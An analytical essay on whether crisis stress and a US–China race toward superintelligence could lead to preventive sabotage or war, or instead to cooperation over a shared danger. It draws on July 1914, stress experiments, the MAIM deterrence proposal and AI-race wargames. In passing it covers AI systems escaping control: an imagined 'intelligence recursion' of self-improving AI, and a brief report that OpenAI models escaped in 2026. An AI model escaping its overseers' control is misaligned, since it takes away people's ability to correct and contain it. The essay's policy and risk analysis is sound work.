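Stress seems to make people only slightly more willing to take risks. Starcke and Brand (2016) combined 32 sets of laboratory data on 1,829 people to compare stressed participants with unstressed ones. Experimenters often induce stress by making someone give a speech to unfriendly judges. Stressed people took more risks and sought rewards more, but the difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one stressed and one calm participant at random, the stressed one would take more risks about 55 per cent of the time.

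The difference was larger, at 0.26, in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and close to zero in the others. Stress may therefore make people worse at recognising bad risks without making them more willing to take risks in general. A leader facing a rival's breakthrough has no safe option, because waiting is also risky, so we cannot predict from a small shift towards risk whether that leader would attack or wait. In some experiments, stress also makes people more cooperative.

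Laboratory evidence that stress makes people care less about the future is also thin. Haushofer, Cornelisse and colleagues (2013) found that stress had no effect on how willing people were to wait for a larger payment. The best-known evidence that leaders think less about the long term in a crisis comes from the archives of July 1914.

### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied messages and memoranda that the leaders of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain wrote during the crisis. He and his colleagues at Stanford drew more than 5,000 statements from such documents and coded each one for how its author saw the situation.

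As the crisis worsened, the leaders wrote more about time pressure and the immediate future. They increasingly described their own actions as forced, while they thought their enemies still had a choice. This is dangerous because each side waits for the other to back down and sees its refusal as proof of hostility.

Kaiser Wilhelm II went further, writing on 30 July that Britain, France and Russia had agreed to use the Austro-Serbian quarrel as a pretext for destroying Germany. They had made no such agreement, and the British cabinet was still divided over whether to fight. Even when they are calm, people often see a rival as more united and calculating than it is, and in a crisis they have less time to notice its internal disagreements.

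Leaders also deferred to their generals' plans. Tsar Nicholas II called off a general mobilisation on 29 July after a telegram from Wilhelm, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to reinstate it the next day. They argued that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt the larger plan. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, said that once the order was reinstated he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind. On 1 August, when Wilhelm briefly hoped to fight Russia but not France, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions.

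Stress explains only part of this. In 1913 the German army stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east, so Wilhelm's options had narrowed before the crisis began. Moltke had also concluded calmly, months before the assassination, that Germany should go to war soon. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

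Holsti's method has weaknesses too. He could not measure stress directly, so he inferred it from how much hostility the leaders perceived. This makes it hard to tell whether stress distorted their view of the enemy or an increasingly hostile enemy caused the stress. And leaders who say they have no choice may be preparing an excuse.

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored leaders' messages in international crises for complexity, meaning how far the writers recognised several points of view and connected them. Complexity was lower in crises that ended in war, such as 1914, than in those that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis. But a leader who has already decided to fight has little reason to write a subtle message, so simple thinking might be a result of the decision instead of its cause.

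### From students to heads of government

Stress could affect a president far more than it affects a student with a hand in ice water. The student's discomfort lasts a few minutes and hardly anything depends on the answer, while a president may have to go for days with little sleep and millions of lives at stake.

The effects of stress could also be smaller in leaders, because people who can stand pressure are more likely to rise in politics. Sherman, Lee and colleagues (2012) compared leaders, many of them military officers and government officials, with people who managed nobody. The leaders had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and reported less anxiety. However, the researchers measured them in ordinary life, not in an emergency.

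Expertise may protect leaders less than they imagine. Joshua Kertzer (2022) analysed 162 pairs of experimental results from giving the same treatment to political elites and to the public. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss laboratory findings just because the participants were students, though probably few of these experiments put anyone under severe stress.

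Leaders also have staffs, who can find options that a stressed person would miss and question a hostile interpretation of the rival's actions. But an adviser who expects the leader to want a quick answer may offer only the plan that is already prepared. Staffs are most useful if they have prepared several responses. The militaries of 1914 had prepared very few, and governments have had much less practice with AI emergencies than those militaries had with mobilisation.

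There is fairly good evidence that people think more narrowly under stress, but only weak evidence that stress itself makes leaders aggressive. The danger is greatest when the first option a leader thinks of is aggressive.

### Why a rival's breakthrough could mean "now or never"

Moltke's argument for an early war would be stronger for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country trying to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage would have to attack before the rival finished building it. If the country could still deter the rival afterwards, the advantage would not have been decisive.

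A small rise in a leader's estimate of a rival's chance of success can be enough to make sabotage look worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's superintelligence would do a country 100 units of harm, sabotage would stop it 75 per cent of the time, and the risk of retaliation adds 30 units of expected harm whether or not the sabotage works. Sabotage then reduces the expected harm if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed without it, so a leader would hold back at an estimate of 35 per cent but attack at 45 per cent.

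But suppose the second leader could wait a month, learn for certain whether the rival's project would succeed, and still be able to sabotage it. Waiting would cut the expected loss from about 41 to 25. Even a leader who is ready to attack should therefore wait if the opportunity will last. The "now or never" pressure arises when the leader believes the opportunity will disappear before better information arrives.

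Stress can make this worse in two ways, even for a leader with no appetite for risk. The leader might see the rival as more hostile or more capable than it is, which could raise the estimate from 35 to 45 per cent. The leader might also consider fewer options, and so overlook waiting or making a telephone call.

Katzke and Futerman add that a country might hope to keep such a war limited. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, preferring the risk of escalation to certain subjection. A non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because it would seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. They also note that American advocates of racing have given China and Russia reason to worry. Dario Amodei, for instance, wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991".

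### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND working paper, 2025), Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into a preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They concluded that the probability of such a war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

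That second finding suggests that a country that is ahead may be more dangerous than one that is behind, although most of the discussion is about the latter attacking out of desperation. This makes some sense, because a government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be better able to protect itself against retaliation, while a government without AGI would have to start a war based on a forecast.

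Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival, and they add that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily during an AI race.

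The long period before anyone has AGI may itself be dangerous. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays with differing views on whether ambiguity in this period is more dangerous than the race itself. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, suggests that faster development could make the situation more stable by making it clearer. Faster development would shorten the period of doubt, but it would also give stressed leaders, who already lack time, even less of it to interpret each new development.

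Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that a "now or never" moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single step would give either country complete dominance. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese officials currently expect a sudden and decisive loss. But he acknowledges that leaders act on what they perceive. A government that wrongly believed such a moment had come could still attack.

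### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a source of stability, an approach it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when they wrote it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that one state's attempt to build superintelligence threatens every other state, whether or not the builder keeps control of it. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If each side knows this, neither will make a bid for dominance. They believe the superpowers are already close to this situation, because large AI projects are easy to see and hard to protect.

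They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement by many AI systems working without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. They think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

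To make the threat less likely to cause a war, they recommend that states agree on the steps of an escalation, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside those centres. MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM a country would act first rather than retaliate after an attack. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, since nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

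Critics raise several practical objections:

- Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.
- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay written with Oscar Delaney, contrasts the lack of an obvious threshold with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line.
- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes.
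- MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to impose a cost, and that the proposal falls short of these conditions.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They say an intelligence recursion is a usable red line because, according to most forecasts, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far.

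This reply is convincing on the first point but much less so on the last. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. But a victim cannot read a malfunction as a warning from a particular rival if it doesn't know who caused it, and it might blame its rival for an ordinary fault. Even an open signal can go wrong when leaders are under stress. In July 1914 Russia planned a partial mobilisation to warn Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. Germany answered that further mobilisation would force it to mobilise too, which helped convince the Russian foreign minister that war was coming.

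In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the threat is to work between the United States and China. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat works.

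These are one person's judgements, but they show how much has to go right for the proposal to work. Even if each step is more likely than not to succeed, the whole sequence probably fails. Delaney also notes that a government may find it psychologically hard to begin such attacks, and that American leaders may refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. The proposal therefore relies on both sides to judge calmly when they are least likely to do so.

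Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own computing sites and essential services harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. In the example with invented numbers, if resilience reduced the loss from 100 to 60, sabotage would be worthwhile only when the rival was at least 67 per cent likely to succeed, so a leader could make a larger mistake about the rival without starting a war. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows whether a country could make itself resilient to a superintelligence.

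### What exercises on AI races have found

No one has seen how two governments would respond to an approaching superintelligence, but people have simulated it in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, competing to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

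In "quite a few" of these games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the side that was ahead from deploying its AI. These were often cyberattacks, but a few games involved nuclear weapons. Players also tried to negotiate near the end, when time was short, and usually failed. In a few games they agreed to slow down or develop the AI together, but in many of those somebody broke the agreement. The facilitators say they became much more worried about a war over AI as they ran more games.

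Cooperation worked best when players began early, built trust over several turns and included strict verification. Players who paused before reaching the most advanced AI often avoided disaster. But no team that had reached it delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The facilitators also came to think that a successful agreement would have to guarantee each government's survival under its own political system, since otherwise the side that was behind had too much to lose.

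This fits the idea that pressure makes people abandon restraint, but the rules of the game could produce the same result. Players know when the last turn is coming, so they have little to gain by waiting. The facilitators sometimes privately ask each party whether it wants to break an agreement, which suggests the idea to them. A turn covers about two years, and nobody measured how stressed the players were.

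The evidence has other limits. The three facilitators designed the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe patterns but don't say how often most of them occurred. Of the games played in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Westerners imagining what those leaders would do. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI or were training to. They may recognise the dangers sooner than a politician would, which makes their failure to delay more troubling.

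A series of RAND exercises better shows how people differ under the same pressure. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran one scenario six times. Participants advising the American president learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

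Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and were prepared to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American development. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Everyone faced the same emergency, so it cannot explain why they disagreed. Their beliefs about AGI explain more, although an exercise without real danger may understate how stress would affect them.

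## Seeing the rival as exposed to the same danger

The safety-minded participants in RAND's exercise may have been more willing to deal with China because people who fear a technology can imagine that a rival fears it too. "Riding the same tiger" is shorthand for this state of mind. The phrase has no known author, but Spencer (2017) came close in *Riding the Nuclear Tiger* when she described Russian and American military analysts as "all riding tigers". Nuclear weapons put both countries in great danger, but both were even more afraid to give them up.

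### What the phrase means

A leader who takes this view believes that the rival faces the same threat, cannot safely stop racing alone either, and is therefore a possible partner in managing the threat. All three beliefs matter. A president who thought China was in danger but could stop whenever it liked would wait for China to stop. A president who thought both countries were stuck, but that nobody in Beijing would ever cooperate, would have no reason to call.

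The image comes from a Chinese proverb, *qí hǔ nán xià*, which means that someone riding a tiger finds it hard to get off. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese idioms related to animals* (2024) explains that people use it to describe a tricky situation that they cannot back out of and have to see through.

SHINE's *Plight of riding a tiger* traces the proverb to a rebellion in AD 328, when a general named Su Jun seized the Chinese capital. Two governors, Wen Jiao and Tao Kan, joined forces against him, but after months of stalemate Tao wanted to take his troops home. Wen told him they were riding a tiger. If Tao left, the coalition might collapse and the rebels would take revenge on him. If the emperor won anyway, the whole court would blame him. Tao stayed, and they defeated the rebels. 5000yan's *骑虎难下 (Riding a Tiger, Hard to Dismount)* gives the source as the *Book of Jin*, an official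 history. Taipei Times' *Chinese practice* (2016) instead credits a line by the poet Li Bai, but Li Bai was born about fifty years after scholars finished the *Book of Jin*.

Wen used the image to persuade an ally to keep fighting, so the proverb supports racing just as well as restraint. The shared-danger view adds the hope that the two countries might be able to stop racing together, even if neither can stop alone.

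A leader who distrusts a rival, and expects it to cheat, can still believe that both countries are in danger. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* notes that, at a time of dire mistrust, the American and Chinese presidents promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on a danger even though neither country can easily check that the other is keeping the promise.

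Friendship is not necessary either. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein discusses two cases in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019). Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. But Sadat's visit to Israel convinced most of Israel's senior leaders that he wanted peace, and after two years of hard bargaining the countries reached an agreement that has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, spoke warmly of each other and met in Singapore and Hanoi, but their second meeting ended without a deal on nuclear weapons.

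Allies against a third state combine their strength to defeat it. The United States and China, however, would each be a source of the danger they were trying to manage, and each could help mainly by doing less.

Under mutual deterrence, each leader fears the other country. One way to tell this fear from fear of a shared danger is to ask whether the leader would still be afraid if the rival vanished overnight. A president who worried only about a Chinese attack would be relieved, but one who doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence would still worry about American laboratories. Nuclear weapons are a mixed case, because a country can have an accident with its own weapons.

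### Recognising a rival's fear

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, offer the most useful theory of how a leader might come to see a rival differently. They divide the security dilemma into a problem of interpretation and a problem of response. A government has to decide whether a rival's military preparations are defensive or aggressive, and then whether to answer with threats or reassurance. It can never be certain of the rival's intentions, partly because most weapons can be used to defend or attack. Even a shield helps an attacker who has a sword. Leaders also cannot fully know what their counterparts are thinking.

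A government that mistakes fear for aggression and responds with threats can create hostility that neither side wanted. Booth and Wheeler call this a security paradox. They think leaders need "security dilemma sensibility" to avoid it, which is the intention and ability to recognise that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Their example is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who began to understand why Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to remove the most threatening ones.

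A leader with this ability can still conclude that a rival is aggressive. Booth and Wheeler then call the situation a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. They also acknowledge a long tradition of advice against giving rivals the benefit of the doubt. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

Posen's advice is harder to follow with superintelligence, because there are two worst cases. One is that the rival wins, and the other is that haste causes a catastrophe. Speeding up to prepare for the first makes the second more likely.

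Security dilemma sensibility is only part of the shared-danger view, because it concerns what two countries fear from each other. An American president could understand that China was building data centres out of fear of America and still decide that America should win the race. To hold the shared-danger view, the president would also have to believe that the technology threatened both countries, whoever built it.

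### How a leader's view might change

The change might happen in five steps:

1. The leader feels that control over the technology is slipping.
2. The leader sees that the rival is in the same position.
3. The leader begins to interpret the rival's actions as signs of fear, not malice.
4. The leader opens a private line to the rival.
5. The leader offers a limited step that the rival can check.

A leader will feel that control is slipping only if they hear about the danger, believe it and blame the technology, and none of this is certain. Company executives may play down an incident, or a president may conclude that one careless company is at fault and that a better-run one would be safe. The Wire China described the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI and superintelligence than its predecessor, and leaders who are sceptical have little reason to fear losing control.

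To see that its rival is exposed to the same danger, a government needs to know what the rival fears, and some of this is public. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, from a security research centre at one of China's leading universities, lists loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, along with cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability. But Xi Jinping may not share an academic's opinion. Each government may also think that only the other is behaving dangerously. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem.

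To reinterpret the rival's actions, a leader needs evidence that fear explains better than ambition does. Either motive could explain a new Chinese data centre, but safety work that delayed China's own best models would be more informative, since a government bent on winning would probably skip it. Even good evidence may fail to persuade because, as Stein explains, people who have classified someone as an enemy tend to explain away signs of peaceful intent. Stress makes this worse by encouraging people to fall back on what they already believe. A leader can also make the opposite mistake and see fear in a rival that really does want to dominate.

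A private line needs someone trustworthy at each end who can reach the leader quickly. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that unofficial talks between experts are valuable but cannot replace direct talks between governments. Secrecy protects a leader from accusations of weakness at home, though a leak could end the conversation. The rival may also suspect a trick, since a country that was falling behind would have good reason to propose a pause.

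The first concrete offer should be small enough that the country making it could survive being cheated, and the rival should be able to confirm it without relying on anyone's word. For instance, a government might shut down part of a large computing site and let the rival watch its power consumption fall. Such a step could be too small to reduce the danger much, and others may sabotage it. In 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other's intentions at a meeting in Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders then wrecked the chance for better relations. A technology company or government ministry that benefited from an AI race might try to do the same.

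If the first step had a 70 per cent chance of happening, and each later step had the same chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would occur only about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is invented, but the proposal deserves the same scepticism as Delaney's estimate that the threat of sabotage has about a 25 per cent chance of working. Wheeler's later book, *Trusting Enemies*, gives some reason for caution. It examines three attempts at trust between hostile leaders, and only the one between the United States and the Soviet Union led to an agreement. In a review also titled *Trusting Enemies*, van de Wetering notes that Wheeler treats security dilemma sensibility as a precondition for bonding between leaders. Stein finds Wheeler's full list of conditions "extraordinarily demanding".

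However, leaders do not have to take the steps in this order. Sadat made his approach in public, and he and Begin never needed to bond. A failed approach is also less dangerous than failed sabotage, because a private call that achieves nothing usually leaves two countries about where they were, while a failed attack on a data centre could start a war.

### Whether stress makes people cooperate

The sequence begins with a frightened leader, so it matters whether fear makes people more cooperative. Psychologists traditionally described the response to stress as "fight or flight". In 2000 Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed that people, especially women, may instead "tend and befriend", protecting their families and seeking safety with others.

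*The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2012) tested whether men do this too. The researchers recruited 72 male students in Zurich and analysed the results of 67. They put 34 under stress with 12 minutes of public speaking and 8 minutes of mental arithmetic. The other 33 read aloud in a low voice and did easy counting. Both groups then played games for real money.

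In one version of the trust game, both players received 14 points if the first player did not trust the second. If the first player did trust the second, the second could share the gains, so that each got 30, or keep 60 and leave the first with nothing. Stressed participants trusted more, were more trustworthy as second player, and shared more in a separate game. They were no more likely to punish unfair offers. They were also no more likely to take risks in a game of chance, so their greater trust does not seem to have come from a general willingness to take risks.

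These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test shared danger. The researchers paired each participant with an anonymous stranger who had not been through the stressful tasks, to rule out a "misery loves company" effect, which the shared-danger view depends on. The strangers also had nothing to do with the participants' stress, whereas China might be one of the main causes of an American president's stress.

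Later experiments produced conflicting results. In *To trust, or not to trust?* (Potts, McCuddy and colleagues, 2019), 96 people played a trust game, and acute stress was associated with less trust overall. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* found that stressed participants became less willing to exert themselves physically to earn a reward for another person.

The best summary is a meta-analysis, *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022), which combined 23 studies with 2,197 participants. Stressed people were less generous and trusting by 0.06 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The kind of stress, the participants' sex and the delay before the game made no clear difference, but the complexity of the decision and whether the money went to a person or a charity seemed to matter.

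An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions to stress in different people. *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving* (Azulay, Guy and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the response depends on the individual and that empathy is one reason. A leader's character may therefore matter more than the stress.

Stanley Schachter came closer to testing shared danger in the 1950s. He told one group of female students that they would receive painful electric shocks and another that the shocks would be mild, then asked whether they would rather wait alone or with others. Twenty of the 32 women expecting painful shocks wanted to wait with others, compared with 10 of the other 30. In a second experiment, all the women expected painful shocks. Six of the ten who could wait with women expecting the same shocks chose to do so, but none of the ten who could wait with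 students seeing an adviser did. Fear may therefore draw people towards others who face the same threat. But Schachter's participants were not rivals, and they gave up nothing by waiting together.

### The Robbers Cave experiment

Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues studied rivals in 1954, when they took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups, kept the groups apart for about a week, and then had them compete for prizes. The groups, which had named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

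Bringing the boys together for meals and films did not help, and they threw food at each other. The researchers then created problems that neither group could easily solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply, offered a film the groups could afford only by pooling their money, and pretended the truck bringing food would not start, so the boys had to pull it with a rope.

One shared problem did not end the hostility. The boys cooperated to restore the water but were fighting again by supper. After several days of such tasks, though, the share of the Rattlers' chosen friends who were Eagles had risen from 6 to 36 per cent, and the share of the Eagles' chosen friends who were Rattlers had risen from 8 to 23 per cent. Sherif deliberately avoided giving the boys a common enemy. He had used one at an earlier camp, where it reduced the hostility for a while, but he thought this method merely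 replaced a small conflict with a larger one.

Critics have found serious problems with this research. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry described a similar experiment that Sherif had abandoned the year before this one. The boys had made friends before the researchers separated them. They refused to turn against each other and began to suspect that the adults were provoking them. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) observed English Sea Scouts who already knew each other and found that competition at their annual camp produced no comparable hostility. Michael Billig pointed out that the researchers were a third group at Sherif's camp, with power over both groups of boys.

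The first two criticisms mainly weaken the claim that competition makes hostility inevitable. They do less to weaken Sherif's finding that shared problems can reduce hostility, but that finding still comes from one camp with 22 children. Billig's criticism matters more for the United States and China, because they have no outside authority like the camp staff to arrange shared problems for them or stop them from fighting in the meantime.

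The boys' problems were also unusually easy to share. Each group could see that the other was thirsty, and neither could gain anything by keeping the water off.

### When a leader fears only the rival's AI

The most serious objection to the shared-danger view is that governments may want superintelligence even if it frightens them, whereas nobody at Robbers Cave wanted to own the blocked water tank. A leader may fear the rival's AI without fearing AI itself, and will then want to go faster.

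The objection also weakens some hopeful precedents. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate. He notes that very different governments have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious diseases and nuclear proliferation. But when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, none of them was giving up an expected chance to dominate the world.

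Many influential Americans fear China's AI more than AI in general. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another towards superintelligence. Fear of losing the first race is a straightforward reason to speed up.

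Even fear of losing control can make a leader race if it applies only to the other side. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, winning is worth 1, losing 0, a catastrophe −3 and mutual restraint 0.6. Suppose an American president thinks that an American project would cause a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time, but a less careful Chinese project would do so 30 per cent of the time. If China holds back, racing is worth 0.8 to the United States, which is better than 0.6. If China races, holding back is worth −0.9 and racing too is worth about −0.7, assuming that the two dangers are independent. The president would therefore race in either case, despite taking the danger seriously.

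Leaders who see the danger as shared have to doubt their own engineers as well as the rival's, and most politicians would find that doubt harder to admit than a fear of China.

Katzke and Futerman reply, with good logic, that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it dangerous to its makers. A consistent leader who feared China's superintelligence for its power would have to fear America's too. But leaders are not always consistent, and a leader who hears that superintelligence could overthrow governments within hours may conclude that the country needs it immediately.

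Another reply is for the United States and China to set up and run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that both obtain the most powerful systems at the same time. The Institute for Law & AI, which proposes this, accepts that coordination would be difficult even if both countries realised that a race was foolish. A joint laboratory would remove much of each country's reason to fear the other's AI, but it would require far more cooperation than a limited first step.

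### Friedman and Mundie's case for cooperation

Some dangers of AI are easier for the US and China to see as shared because neither government wants what causes them. Friedman makes this argument with Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's head of research and strategy, in the 2025 New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. They expect AI to give criminals and terrorists enough power to destabilise both countries long before the two go to war with each other.

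Friedman and Mundie also argue that distrust of AI could damage trade. Once AI is in every product, from cars to artificial hips, each country may suspect that the other's exports are used for spying or worse, as American officials already suspect of TikTok. Friedman jokes that America would then be able to sell China only soybeans, and China could sell only soy sauce in return. He and Mundie propose "co-opetition" instead, in which the two countries compete to build the best AI but cooperate to prevent the worst outcomes.

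They want every AI system in a trusted zone to contain a "trust adjudicator" that would check each action before the system carried it out. The adjudicator would apply each country's own laws first, then widely shared moral principles such as honesty and respect for life. Mundie and some colleagues tried a small version by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries, and he said it showed promise. Three working groups, modelled on nuclear arms control, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy.

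Friedman and Mundie are most convincing about criminals, because neither government gains when a terrorist gets a better weapon. They are less convincing about superintelligence, since they accept that the first country to build it would gain extraordinary advantages and that neither country will want to slow down. Their adjudicator is also a poor first step, because each government would have to give it access to its most important systems without fully controlling it. The plan therefore depends on the trust it is supposed to create.

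Friedman writes that the two countries "will have no choice" but to cooperate. But a situation can make cooperation wise without making leaders choose it. The argument that structure makes a race inevitable has a similar weakness. Later in the column, he and Mundie admit that a shared framework may be impossible.

There is some evidence that China's leaders could come to share America's fears. Mundie, who takes part in talks with American and Chinese experts, often senses that the Chinese are far more worried about the dangers of AI than many people in American industry or government. This is one man's impression, and experts who attend such talks are probably more worried than most officials.

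The column also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares humanity to someone with a cute tiger cub. The owner should worry unless they are certain it won't kill them when it grows up. Unlike the rider in the proverb, the owner can still give the tiger away. If Hinton's comparison is the better one, it would be safer to cooperate early, before anyone is frightened enough to want to.

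### Three imagined warnings

A leader's fears would depend on the emergency. In the earlier trust dilemma, with dangers of 20 and 30 per cent, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 11 per cent likely to hold back. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how three warnings might change that threshold for an American president.

| Warning | What changes in the president's mind | Restraint is better if China is more than this likely to hold back |
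|---|---|---|
| A Chinese breakthrough | Losing now seems worth −1 instead of 0 | 56% |
| An American model escapes | The dangers now seem to be 25% and 35% | 4% |
| An accident harms both countries | The dangers now seem to be 25% and 35% | 4% |

News that a Chinese laboratory had built a rapidly self-improving AI would be the warning most likely to speed up a race, because it would make defeat seem both closer and worse to the president. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was a milder warning of this kind. The Daily Caller News Foundation recalls that people called it a "Sputnik moment", a comparison that encourages Americans to expand their own programme rather than talk to China. News of a self-improving Chinese AI would encourage the president to see a shared danger only if it also showed that the Chinese engineers were losing control of it, and even then the president might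 blame Chinese carelessness.

If an American model escapes instead, the president can no longer assume that only Chinese AI is dangerous. But China may not know about the escape and may not change its plans, so the president has no new reason to expect restraint from Beijing. The president may also want to hide the escape, out of embarrassment or fear that China will exploit it. Telling Beijing privately would be risky, but the risk might make the warning more believable, since governments seldom make up failures that humiliate them.

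OpenAI's models escaped in 2026. By mid-September, after the first of these incidents, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The timing fits the idea that a country's own failures can make it more willing to talk, but the two governments also had other reasons to discuss AI.

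An accident that harmed both countries would be the most promising warning. If an AI agent spread out of control through banking networks and stopped electronic payments in America and China for three days, both leaders would see the danger at the same time, and each would know the other had seen it. The president would therefore need less confidence in Chinese restraint and have more reason to expect it.

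Robert Wright makes a hopeful case in his newsletter, Nonzero, that an AI calamity could be profoundly alarming without killing large numbers of people. Trump has few fixed ideological commitments and cares a great deal about his popularity, so Wright thinks public alarm could lead him to make a deal with China that he would otherwise reject. Trump's flexibility could also make the deal fragile, since he might abandon it once the public calmed down.

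This could fail, most obviously, if each country blames the other. COVID-19 harmed both countries and worsened their relations. An AI accident could be even harder to interpret, because a runaway agent and a deliberate cyberattack might look the same for the first few days. A president who mistook the accident for a Chinese weapon would react as if China had made a breakthrough, and the 4 per cent in the table could rise to 56 per cent.

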